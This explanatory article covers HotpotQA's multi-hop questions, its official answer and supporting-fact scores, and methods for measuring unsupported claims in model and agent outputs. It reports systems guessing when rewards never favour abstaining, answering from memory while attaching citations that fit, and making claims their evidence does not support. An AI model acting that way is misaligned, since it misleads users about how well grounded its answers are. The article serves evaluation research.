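# Answer accuracy and unsupported claims in multi-hop question answering on HotpotQA

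## What does HotpotQA ask for, and what is an unsupported claim?

HotpotQA is a dataset of 112,779 questions for training and testing systems that answer questions from text. The questions are multi-hop, which means that answering them requires combining facts from more than one document, in this case two Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford, the Montreal institute Mila and Google published the dataset in 2018. Each question comes with a short reference answer and a list of the sentences that lead to it, so researchers can score a system's evidence as well as its answer.

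The two scores can disagree. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can give the right answer but support it with a statement that appears nowhere in the passages it read. It can also have the right passages and still answer wrongly. Answer accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. An unsupported claim is a statement in the system's output that the text used to check it does not support.

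### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, first tried asking crowd workers to write questions about arbitrary sets of paragraphs. This worked badly because most sets had too little in common for a sensible question connecting them. The researchers then turned to Wikipedia's links, recording every link from the opening paragraph of one article to another article in the October 2017 English Wikipedia. The subject of the linked article can usually serve as a "bridge entity". For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke, who is the bridge entity, and then look up his birthday.

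Some links were not useful, because all kinds of articles link to country pages but share little with them, and because workers struggled to write questions about highly technical topics. The researchers therefore restricted the bridges to pages they had picked by category. Workers saw the two linked paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and gave the answer. They also marked the sentences they had used, which the dataset calls supporting facts.

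About a quarter of the time, the collection procedure picked two paragraphs for a comparison question. The paragraphs describe things of the same kind, taken from one of 42 lists, and the worker writes a question comparing them, such as which of two basketball players played for more teams. Some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers because these questions can make the reader use both articles. The article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but the reader needs both bands' articles to answer whether they are from the same country.

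Yang and colleagues also checked by hand whether the questions worked as intended. In a sample of 100 from the development and test sets, 42 required identifying a bridge and then looking something up about it, and 27 were comparisons. Six needed only one of the two paragraphs, and two had no answer in the text. The development and test questions are also the harder part of the collection, because the researchers kept the questions that their own 2018 model answered with confidence for training.

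### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

The dataset has two settings. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the ones the worker saw, and the other eight are distractors, which the researchers found by searching Wikipedia for text that shares words with the question. The needed evidence is always among the ten paragraphs, and the system has to pick it out.

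In the full-wiki setting, the system gets the question and the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them, and has to find the right two itself, a step called retrieval. The 2018 model's answers exactly matched the reference on 45.5% of test questions in the distractor setting, but on only 25.2% in the full-wiki setting. Nearly all of the drop was on bridge questions. On the development set, exact matches on those fell from 43.4% to 19.8%, while those on comparison questions fell only from 48.6% to 43.9%. Bridge questions are harder to search for because they don't name the bridge, whereas comparison questions usually name both of their subjects.

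### The Malfunkshun question

The paper's opening example asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The reference answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs contain eight sentences, paraphrased here:

| No. | Article | Content | Supporting fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to Olympus | This is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. | Yes |
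| 2 | Return to Olympus | It came out after the band split and after its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, died of an overdose in 1990. | Yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and issued them on his own label. | No |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The group formed in Seattle in 1987. | Yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990. | No |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped make it a leading Seattle band. | Yes |
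| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of its debut, "Apple". | Yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | "Apple" came out a few months later. | No |

A careful reader starts with sentence 7 and learns that someone called Wood died just before "Apple" was released. Sentences 4 and 6 give his full name, Andrew Wood, and link him to Mother Love Bone. Wood is the bridge to the other article, where the reader learns from sentence 2 that he had been the singer of an earlier band and finds the band's name in sentence 1.

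Sentences 1 and 2 also allow a shortcut, because they mention a member of Mother Love Bone who died and his previous band. A system given only the article on *Return to Olympus* could well answer "Malfunkshun" correctly without any information about "Apple" or when Wood died relative to its release.

### Correct, true, supported and relied upon

Suppose that a system has read all eight sentences and produces this output (an invented one):

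> Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone died days before "Apple" was due out. He had formed Malfunkshun with his brother Kevin. The answer is Malfunkshun.

The answer is correct because it matches the reference. To check the rest of the output, a person or a second model splits it into claims, which are single statements that can be checked one at a time, and compares each with an evidence set, here the eight sentences. Whoever makes that comparison is called the support judge. Sentences 6 and 7 support the claim about Wood's death. The claim that links Wood to Malfunkshun is unsupported as written, because sentence 2 identifies him as the band's singer but none of the eight sentences mentions a brother or the forming of the band.

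The claim is also true, since Andrew and Kevin Wood started the band in 1980. Replacing Kevin with Stone Gossard would make it false, but neither version has any support in the eight sentences. A judge who looks only at the evidence set cannot tell the two versions apart, and is not supposed to. For its grounding check, *PageRecall* (2026), a benchmark for questions about scientific literature, explicitly instructs its judge to count a true claim as unsupported if the cited page does not state it.

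A supported claim can also be false. Sentence 1 fully supports "Malfunkshun released only one album", but the claim is now false because the band re-formed in 2005 and has since released more albums, including *Monument* and *Glow*.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define support in a way that fits all these cases. A set of passages *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately leave out whether *s* is true, which depends on how good the source is. The test allows inference, including across several passages. If a text gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, then according to that text he was 25 when it came out, even though the number 25 appears nowhere.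 Multi-hop answers need this allowance. Neither Malfunkshun paragraph contains the whole answer, so a rule that required a single matching sentence would reject a good explanation.

Deciding whether a text supports a claim takes judgment about how much background knowledge a reader may add. Rashkin and colleagues give a hard case in which a text lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, which total 558 minutes. If the text identifies the films only by title, it supports a claim about the length of "the trilogy" only for a reader who already knows that these films make it up.

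"Correct" means that the answer agrees with the reference answer, which can be faulty. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for search agents that includes an audit of HotpotQA questions, lists one that asks how many times the author of *Negotiating with the Dead* has been on the Booker Prize shortlist. Its reference answer is out of date. Another asks which award the physicist behind the Rabi cycle won, and has more than one right answer. A system can give a true, well-supported answer to either question and still be marked wrong.

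The marked supporting facts have a similar limit, so a mismatch with them does not by itself make a claim unsupported. They record what one worker used, and Yang and colleagues found that workers agree less about supporting facts than about answers. For example, sentence 3 is not marked, but it is in the evidence set, so a claim that Gossard compiled the album is still supported. In the full-wiki setting, a system could also skip both paragraphs and use the article on Andrew Wood, which covers both bands and his death. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a version of the dataset that spreads the evidence across languages, notes that the labels are not exhaustive and that a system may find another valid chain.

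A system relies on evidence when the evidence changes what it produces, not when the two merely agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of Germany's capital. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document, or produced it from its training and then attached a document that fits. The output is identical in both cases. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Other papers use "faithful" for support alone, so the term is ambiguous unless a paper defines it.

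A system may answer HotpotQA questions from memory rather than from the passages it is given, because the facts come from Wikipedia, which models have usually seen in training. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on a search system for multi-hop questions, calls HotpotQA increasingly a "near-solved dataset" and reports that Google's Gemini scored surprisingly well on it without any passages. Gemini's score without passages was much lower on MuSiQue, a dataset whose makers tried harder to prevent shortcuts. Determining whether a system relied on its evidence requires an experiment, such as altering the passages and checking whether the answer changes, because the output alone doesn't show this.

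### Agents and abstention

In 2018, systems searched once and then answered. Much current work uses agents, which are language models that decide what to search for, read the results, and search again if needed. For the Malfunkshun question, an agent might look up "Apple", find Wood's name, and then search for Wood. An agent's evidence set is usually everything its searches returned, so two agents given the same question can retrieve different evidence, and a claim may be supported in one run but not the other.

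An agent can also stop without answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tests search agents on HotpotQA and two similar datasets, defines the last step as either an answer or an abstention, such as "not enough information". They argue that the usual training discourages abstention. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so guessing never earns less than abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses a similar reward for its HotpotQA task. An answer earns full reward if it exactly matches the reference, partial reward if it shares enough words with it, and zero otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the explanation is supported.

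In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) say that a system should abstain until its context contains enough evidence, and answer from then on. For each question they prepare four contexts: barely related text, partial evidence, just enough evidence, and more than enough. Given only the article on Mother Love Bone, a system should abstain on the Malfunkshun question, even if it could name the band from memory. Of the versions they compared, a small model trained only to answer matched the reference answers best. But it also gave answers without support in its context to 24.8% of ordinary answerable questions, against 8.3% for a version trained on all four contexts.

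An answer without support can still be right by luck. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave a model artificial puzzles with one decisive value missing and a tool that would reveal it. In 21 of 64 cases, the model committed to an answer without enough evidence. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. The near-even split is partly due to the design, because each puzzle had one hidden version that made the answer right and another that made it wrong. The model saw the same text under both versions, so the right answers had no more support than the wrong ones.

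### Two systems with the same accuracy

A fully supported answer is an output in which every checked claim has support. This gives each output two marks, right or wrong and fully supported or not. Take two invented systems, A and B, that each answer 100 questions:

| | Fully supported | Not fully supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | A: 70, B: 50 | A: 10, B: 30 | 80 each |
| Answer wrong | A: 0, B: 20 | A: 20, B: 0 | 20 each |
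| Total | 70 each | 30 each | 100 each |

Systems A and B both have 80% accuracy, and both produce fully supported outputs 70% of the time. But system B gives a right answer with at least one unsupported claim three times as often as system A. System B also has 20 wrong answers in which every claim is supported. For example, the reply "Andrew Wood, who died days before 'Apple' was due out" would contain no unsupported claims, but it would be wrong because it names a man when the question asks for a band.

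The totals do set limits. Let *a* be accuracy, *s* the share of outputs that are fully supported, and *x* the share that is both right and fully supported. Then *x* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *s*. It cannot fall below *a* + *s* − 1 either: with 80 right answers there are only 20 wrong ones, so at least 50 of the 70 fully supported outputs must belong to right answers. The share that is right but not fully supported is *a* − *x*, and it follows that

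max(0, *a* − *s*) ≤ *a* − *x* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *s*).

With *a* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.70, the range is 10% to 30%. System A is at 10% and system B is at 30%.

To know where a system falls in the range, an evaluator needs to know whether each answer is correct and whether it is supported. Two published averages are not enough. Assuming that support and correctness are unrelated would give an estimate of 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. That assumption would have been reasonable for the small sample in *PageRecall*, where 22 of 25 supported multiple-choice answers and 15 of 16 unsupported ones were correct, but there is no reason to expect the same of another system or dataset.

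Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, report such a joint count for two systems, NEMORI and SimpleMem, on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations. A model judge marked 80.7% of NEMORI's answers and 81.2% of SimpleMem's as correct. In a weighted sample of 240 questions, checked against the original conversations, 62.2% of NEMORI's outputs and 82.3% of SimpleMem's were fully supported. Only 55.4% of NEMORI's and 73.6% of SimpleMem's were both correct and fully supported.

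Much of that gap comes from length. NEMORI made 4.90 claims per answer and SimpleMem 2.38, and a longer explanation has more chances to include an unsupported claim, which is enough to fail the test. Individual claims were supported at similar rates, 91.2% for NEMORI and 93.3% for SimpleMem. When Li and colleagues counted only the claims that made up the final answer, the difference in full support shrank from 20 points to under six.

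## How does HotpotQA score answers and supporting facts?

HotpotQA's official scores compare a system's answer and the sentences it selects as supporting facts with the answer a crowd worker wrote and the sentences that worker marked. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, takes only an answer and a list of sentences for each question, so any explanation a system writes to justify its answer does not affect its score.

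### Scoring the answer

The script normalises the system's answer and the reference answer by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Exact match is 1 if the two normalised answers are identical and 0 otherwise.

Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *c* be the number of words that the two normalised answers have in common. Precision, *P*, is *c* divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Recall, *R*, is *c* divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

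F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a system answers the Malfunkshun question with "the band Malfunkshun". Normalisation removes "the" and leaves two words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is 0, although a reader would probably accept the answer.

Yes-or-no questions get no partial credit. If either answer is just "yes" or "no" after normalisation, F1 is 0 unless the two are identical. The reply "Yes, both are American" therefore scores 0 against the reference "yes". The script removes only basic keyboard punctuation, so "Malfunkshun" in curly quotation marks scores 0 on both exact match and F1.

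*CRITIC* (2023), a paper on language models that use outside tools to revise their answers, checked 100 HotpotQA cases by hand, which gives an idea of how often automatic scoring rejects correct answers. Its automatic rule accepted any answer with an F1 above 0.6, which would include "the band Malfunkshun". People still judged 29% of the rejected first answers to be correct, and 49% of the rejected answers after revision. Most of these were worded differently from the reference, and in the others the reference was wrong or outdated. The share probably rose after revision because the model had corrected some of its real mistakes, while the faulty references had not changed.

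### Scoring the sentences and the joint scores

The script identifies a sentence by the title of its article and its position in the paragraph. Supporting-fact precision is the share of the system's selected sentences that the crowd worker marked, and recall is the share of the marked sentences that the system selected. Supporting-fact F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Supporting-fact exact match is 1 only if the system selected exactly the sentences that the crowd worker marked.

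For the joint scores, the script multiplies the answer's precision by the supporting facts' precision, does the same with recall, and then combines the two products:

joint *P* = answer *P* × supporting-fact *P*

joint *R* = answer *R* × supporting-fact *R*

joint F1 = 2 × joint *P* × joint *R* / (joint *P* + joint *R*).

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences both match exactly.

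The marked sentences for the Malfunkshun question are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. A system that answers "Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1 and 6 has an answer precision and recall of 1. Both of its sentences are marked, so supporting-fact precision is also 1, but it found only two of the five, so recall is 0.4. Joint precision is 1, joint recall is 0.4, and joint F1 is 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.57. If the system answers "the band Malfunkshun" instead, joint precision drops to 0.5 and joint F1 to 0.44. Some other possible outputs show how the scores behave:

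| Answer | Sentences selected | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malfunkshun | 1, 6 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| the band Malfunkshun | 1, 6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Malfunkshun | 6, 7 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Malfunkshun | all eight | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Andrew Wood | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

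Selecting sentences 6 and 7 earns the same score as selecting 1 and 6, even though neither 6 nor 7 mentions Malfunkshun. Selecting all eight sentences scores higher than either pair, but selecting every sentence in all ten paragraphs would score poorly because they contain far more unmarked sentences.

The script calculates joint F1 for each question and then averages over all questions, so a system's joint F1 cannot be calculated from its average answer F1 and average supporting-fact F1. If the system gives no answer or no list of supporting sentences for a question, that question gets a joint F1 of 0 and still counts in the average.

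### Scores of people and systems

Yang and colleagues published a model with the dataset in 2018. On the development set in the distractor setting, it had an answer F1 of 58.28%, a supporting-fact F1 of 66.66% and a joint F1 of 40.86%. Its joint exact match was 11.56%. In the full-wiki setting, its joint F1 was 17.73% and its joint exact match was 2.54%.

Joint exact match counts the questions where both the answer and the set of supporting sentences match exactly, so it shows how often the two coincide. The 2018 model's answer matched exactly on 44.44% of the distractor questions. That figure consists of 11.56% where the model also selected exactly the marked sentences and 32.88% where it selected a different set. On another 10.39% of the questions, it selected exactly the marked sentences but its answer did not match exactly.

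To get human scores, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from the development and test sets and asked at least three more workers to answer each one and mark its supporting facts. They then treated the original worker as the system, and scored that worker's answer and sentences against whichever of the new workers' responses gave the highest F1. They also calculated an upper bound by scoring each worker against all the others and keeping the best result for each question. The 2018 model's scores on the same 1,000 questions are higher than on the full development set:

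| | Answer exact match | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact exact match | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 model, ten paragraphs | 60.88 | 68.99 | 30.99 | 74.67 | 20.06 | 52.37 |
| 2018 model, only the two needed paragraphs | 65.87 | 74.67 | 59.76 | 90.41 | 41.54 | 68.15 |
| Original worker | 83.60 | 91.40 | 61.50 | 90.04 | 52.30 | 82.55 |
| Upper bound for people | 96.80 | 98.77 | 87.40 | 97.56 | 84.60 | 96.37 |

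People agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, especially on exact match. A supporting-fact exact match of 61.50% means that on 38.5% of questions, none of the new workers marked the same set of sentences as the original worker. On 12.6% of questions, no two workers marked the same set. But their choices usually overlapped, so F1 is still about 90. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts may be more subjective than answering.

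Later systems have reached the same level. On the HotpotQA leaderboard, where the newest entry dates from June 2024, the best system in the distractor setting was Beam Retrieval, entered in 2023, with an answer F1 of 85.04, a supporting-fact F1 of 90.09 and a joint F1 of 77.54. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a chain of language models that select paragraphs, then select sentences, and then answer. The best version scored 89.01 for the answer and 79.70 jointly on the development set. Its selectors reached an F1 of 98.24 for paragraphs and 89.63 for sentences without being told which paragraphs were correct.

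Supporting-fact F1 is close to 90 for the original workers, for both of these systems, and for the 2018 model when it had only the two needed paragraphs. At this level, much of the remaining error is probably disagreement about which sentences to mark, since the systems almost always find the right paragraphs. The human figure is not strictly comparable, because people were scored against the best of several references and the systems against only one. Systems also have an advantage over a person marking sentences for the first time, because they learn from about 90,000 training questions which sentences workers tend to mark.

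### How good are the supporting-fact labels?

The supporting-fact labels usually cover enough to answer the question. Yang and colleagues' 2018 model had an answer F1 of 66.98 on the development set when given only the labeled sentences, compared with 63.58 when given both full paragraphs. If the labels often left out essential information, the model should have scored lower with only the labeled sentences.

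Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) argue in *R4C* that only part of the marked text for the Malfunkshun question contributes to the reasoning. Sentence 1 states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, and they think only the second fact matters. That is debatable, because Sentence 2 refers to Malfunkshun only as "the band", so a reader needs the first fact to know which band Andrew Wood sang for. But they are right more generally that a sentence can contain several facts, and selecting it doesn't show which of them a system used.

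Inoue and colleagues therefore asked workers to write out the reasoning for HotpotQA questions as a series of short relations, such as "Andrew Wood – is lead singer of – Malfunkshun". The dataset has 4,588 questions with three explanations each. To see how much good explanations vary, they had qualified workers write another explanation for each of 100 questions and compared it with the references. The average F1 was 69.0 with one reference and 75.6 with the best of three, so even qualified workers describe the same reasoning in different ways. A simple program that extracted every relation from the marked sentences scored only 16.5, mostly because it produced many irrelevant ones. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, cites this work in arguing that classifying sentences as supporting or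 non-supporting cannot test reasoning.

The data also contains mistakes. *XHotpotQA* reports a development question with a supporting fact labelled as sentence 902 of a paragraph that has far fewer sentences. No system that selects real sentences can get a full score on that question. Another development question has a blank sentence in one of its paragraphs. Because of such faults in the original data, one version of *XHotpotQA* lost 50 of its 23,066 questions, or about 0.2%. These faults were found because they broke the translation process, but a label pointing to the wrong existing sentence would not have broken it.

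It is less clear how often the labels leave out an equally good sentence, because hand checks such as the one in *CRITIC* have looked at answers rather than supporting facts. The disagreement between workers suggests that such omissions are common. They also affect the scores a good deal, because most questions have few marked sentences. Barati and colleagues count two supporting facts in 4,990 of the 7,405 development questions, three in 1,774, and at least four in 641. If a question has two marked sentences and a system replaces one of them with an equally good unmarked one, its supporting-fact F1 falls from 1 to 0.5.

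### Why these scores do not measure unsupported claims

The invented output from earlier includes the unsupported claim that Andrew Wood formed Malfunkshun with his brother Kevin. If the system also submits sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 as supporting facts, it gets full marks on every official score, because the scoring script never receives the claim.

A system can also lose points for a supported claim. If it adds that Stone Gossard compiled the album and selects the unmarked sentence 3 as the source, supporting-fact precision falls to 5/6, F1 to 0.91 and joint exact match from 1 to 0. A full-wiki system that relied on the article on Andrew Wood would lose credit in the same way.

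A supporting-fact score can be low for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is supported. RoBERTa-L Two-step, an entry on the HotpotQA leaderboard, has an answer F1 of 80.36 and a supporting-fact F1 of 64.01, but its supporting-fact exact match is 1.10% and its joint exact match is 0.76%. A system would show a similar pattern if it nearly always selected one sentence too many. If it selected both marked sentences and one extra, its supporting-fact F1 would be 0.8 and its exact match 0.

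York University submitted two systems, GAR and GAR-NOSF, with almost the same answer F1 in the distractor setting, 71.40 and 71.17. Their supporting-fact F1 scores were 87.27 and 54.76. The suffix probably means that GAR-NOSF was trained without the supporting-fact labels. If so, GAR may have scored higher partly because it learned which sentences crowd workers mark. The scores cannot separate this effect from a difference in how well the selected sentences support the answers.

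*XHotpotQA* reports a similar gap within one system. Its best pipeline had an answer F1 of 51.62 and a joint F1 of 40.49 on the multilingual questions. The paper says this may be because the system found other valid evidence, divided the evidence differently from the workers, relied on prior knowledge, or guessed. Only the last two involve an answer without support from the selected sentences, and telling the four apart requires reading the individual outputs. The paper suggests that a future version could accept alternative evidence after review, or test whether the selected sentences imply the answer, which is closer to claim-by-claim checking.

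### Scores that connect the sentences to the answer

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, object to joint F1 because it never compares the selected sentences with the answer the system gave. They found two common faults in existing models' outputs. Some answers came from a sentence the model had not selected, and some selected sentences were unrelated to the answer. A system that answers "Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 6 and 7 has the first fault, but joint F1 does not distinguish it from a system that selects 1 and 6.

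They also argue that joint F1 can give no credit for a useful explanation of a wrong answer. Suppose a system answers "Pearl Jam" and selects sentence 3, which mentions Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam. A user could read that sentence and see that the system had confused Gossard with Wood, but the system scores 0 on both its answer and its supporting facts.

Schuff and colleagues propose two other scores, neither of which needs reference labels. The first, the answer-location score or LocA, checks where the answer appears. If *i* is the share of answers found inside the selected sentences and *o* the share found in other sentences, then

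LocA = *i* / (1 + *o*).

The shares may not add up to 1, because some answers come from article titles, which a system cannot select. The score suits models that copy their answers from the text, as most HotpotQA models did in 2020. For a language model that answers in its own words, an evaluator would first have to decide which sentence the answer came from.

The second is the fact-removal score, or FARM. An evaluator deletes up to *k* of the selected sentences, starting with the one the model considered most relevant, runs the model again, and records the share of questions on which the answer changes, *u*. The evaluator then does the same with up to *k* unselected sentences, which gives a second share, *v*. The score is

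FARM = *u* / (1 + *v*).

A high FARM score means that the answer usually depends on the sentences the model selected and seldom on the others. The measure is imperfect because if two selected sentences each contain enough to answer the question, deleting one may not change the answer.

Schuff and colleagues started from a 2019 model that improved on the HotpotQA baseline and changed it in two ways. The "select and forget" version first selects sentences and then blanks out the rest before answering. The other version has an extra penalty in training, meant to tie the answer to the selected sentences. They tested each change separately and then both together on the distractor development set, with *k* set to 4:

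| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 | FARM | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 63.76 | 79.34 | 52.51 | 66.20 | 60.49 |
| Select and forget | 59.99 | 80.07 | 50.71 | 75.54 | 70.60 |
| Extra penalty | 63.56 | 75.60 | 49.66 | 73.32 | 67.92 |
| Both changes | 60.60 | 77.53 | 48.99 | 76.64 | 75.56 |

The original model has the best joint F1 but the worst FARM and LocA, and the model with both changes ranks the opposite way on all three. The original model took 11.55% of its answers from sentences it had not selected, compared with 1.53% for select and forget.

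To find out which scores matter to users, Schuff and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether the answers to 25 HotpotQA questions each were correct. Each person saw either a single model's answers and selected sentences or the reference answers and marked sentences. The researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the answer and responses that took under 15 seconds or over five minutes. Compared with the original model, the share of correct judgments was 10.79% higher with the extra penalty and 9.17% higher with select and forget. People also accepted 6.43% fewer wrong answers with the extra penalty and 9.25% fewer with select and forget.

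Joint F1 ranked the three models in the opposite order to how often people correctly judged their answers. FARM and LocA matched the ranking by how rarely people accepted wrong answers, but not the ranking by correct judgments overall. Supporting-fact recall matched the ranking by correct judgments, which may mean that users benefit from seeing more of the relevant text even when it comes with some irrelevant sentences.

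This is weak evidence for choosing one score over another. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 scores with ten human measures, but they used only three models. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so any score has a one-in-six chance of agreeing with a human measure by luck. The study better supports their criticism of joint F1, because the model with the highest joint F1 was the one whose mistakes people found hardest to spot.

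### What agent papers still report

Papers on agents have mostly reported the answer scores (exact match and F1) and omitted the supporting-fact and joint scores. Common tools make it easy to report answer scores alone. For example, the sample output of the HotpotQA evaluator in LlamaIndex, a software library for connecting language models to documents, shows the question, the response, the correct answer, exact match and F1.

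Part of the reason is that the official script needs article titles and sentence numbers, while an agent usually returns prose, and its search tool may divide Wikipedia into passages that don't match HotpotQA's sentences. Language models can produce the required list when asked, as in the work of Barati and colleagues, but their system is a fixed pipeline that reads ten supplied paragraphs and does not decide what to search for. Where researchers have scored both answers and supporting facts, some changes to an agent's prompt raised answer F1 but lowered supporting-fact F1.

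## How is an unsupported-claim rate calculated?

HotpotQA's official script does not check explanations, so evaluators calculate unsupported-claim rates with a procedure developed for longer texts. They collect the output, split it into claims, choose an evidence set, judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and combine the verdicts into one number. Their choices at each step can change that number substantially for the same output.

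The procedure comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on machine-written biographies. FActScore splits a text into short facts, retrieves evidence for each one from Wikipedia, and checks whether the evidence supports it (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024). SAFE, a 2024 successor, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

RAGAS, by Es and colleagues, applies the same idea to systems that retrieve text before they answer. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes how RAGAS uses a model to turn the answer into short statements and then decide whether the retrieved text supports each one. The faithfulness score is the number of supported statements divided by the total, so the unsupported-claim rate is 1 minus this score. Researchers still use RAGAS in 2026, but newer evaluations of agents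 check claims against the full record of an agent's searches, and some also search the web for further evidence.

### Splitting the output into claims

An evaluator can check either the final answer alone or the whole explanation. A name such as "Malfunkshun" is not a claim on its own, but the RAGAS splitting prompt includes the question, so the model can turn the name into a statement such as "Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun". The two HotpotQA paragraphs support that statement, so the unsupported-claim rate for the answer alone is 0%.

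The invented output about Andrew Wood and his brother Kevin has two more sentences. If each sentence is one claim, there are three claims, and only the one about forming the band with Kevin is unsupported, which makes the rate 33%. A finer split gives six claims and a rate of 50%:

| Claim | Supported by the two paragraphs? |
|---|---|
| Andrew Wood was a member of Mother Love Bone. | Yes |
| Andrew Wood died days before "Apple" was due out. | Yes |
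| Andrew Wood formed Malfunkshun. | No |
| Andrew Wood had a brother called Kevin. | No |
| Kevin Wood helped to form Malfunkshun. | No |
| Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun. | Yes |

Splitting claims too little can hide errors. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking up compound claims for fact-checking, a model that judges a three-part claim in one pass may accept the whole claim if the evidence strongly supports two parts, even when it contradicts the third.

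Splitting an answer too finely counts the same fact several times. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence describes the museum but doesn't rank it, one unsupported opinion counts twice. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) cites earlier work showing that FActScore-type scores are sensitive to the splitting method.

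A short claim can also lose context that a judge needs. A judge can't check "He had formed Malfunkshun" without knowing who "he" is. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 texts. One claim misstated the original text, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), another fact-checking paper, tested a remedy in which the judge checks each small fact a second time with the full claim beside it.

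*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on 230 real financial questions, gives unusually detailed rules for splitting text into claims. Each claim contains one value, event, source or cause. The model that splits the text must divide a sentence wherever evidence could support one part and not the other, and must keep the qualifiers. It leaves out forecasts, opinions, recommendations and descriptions of the agent's own process. Every later analysis uses the same fixed list of claims.

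Leaving out opinions matters because no source can support them. Song and colleagues criticise FActScore and SAFE for extracting everything, including a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, and then penalising the system when the search finds no evidence. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. HotpotQA explanations contain few opinions, but agents produce remarks such as "I should search for the singer next", which would inflate the rate if counted as claims.

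### Choosing the evidence set

HotpotQA's two marked paragraphs do not support the claim about Kevin. If an agent had also retrieved Wikipedia's article on Malfunkshun, which names both brothers as founders, the agent's evidence would support the claim. If the evaluator allowed all of Wikipedia as evidence, the claim would count as supported whether or not the agent had opened the article. For the six claims above, the unsupported-claim rate is 50% when checked against the marked paragraphs and 0% when checked against all of Wikipedia.

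Checking claims against the marked paragraphs uses the same evidence for every system, but it penalises an agent that finds good evidence elsewhere. Checking them against the retrieved passages shows whether the agent had grounds for what it wrote. Checking them against all of Wikipedia comes closer to testing whether they are true, and an agent that answers entirely from memory can score well.

*AgenticFinBench* shows the size of the effect because it checks claims twice. An auditing agent first looks for support in the record of what the tested agent's tools returned. The tested agent's own reasoning doesn't count as evidence, and a calculated figure counts as supported only if its inputs appear in the record. The auditor then judges whether the claim is true, searching the web where the record is not enough. A claim is "unconfirmed" if the first check finds no support and the second doesn't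 verify it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a higher share of claims with no support in the record than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (16.2% versus 3.5%), but a lower share of unconfirmed claims (1.4% versus 2.0%). DeepSeek ran on Pi, a program that gives a model its tools.

The record also has to be complete. When the model Seed-2.1-pro was tested in an app called Trae Work, 99.0% of its claims had no support in the record, but the benchmark had only a partial record of what the tools did. Some of those claims may have had support that the auditor never saw.

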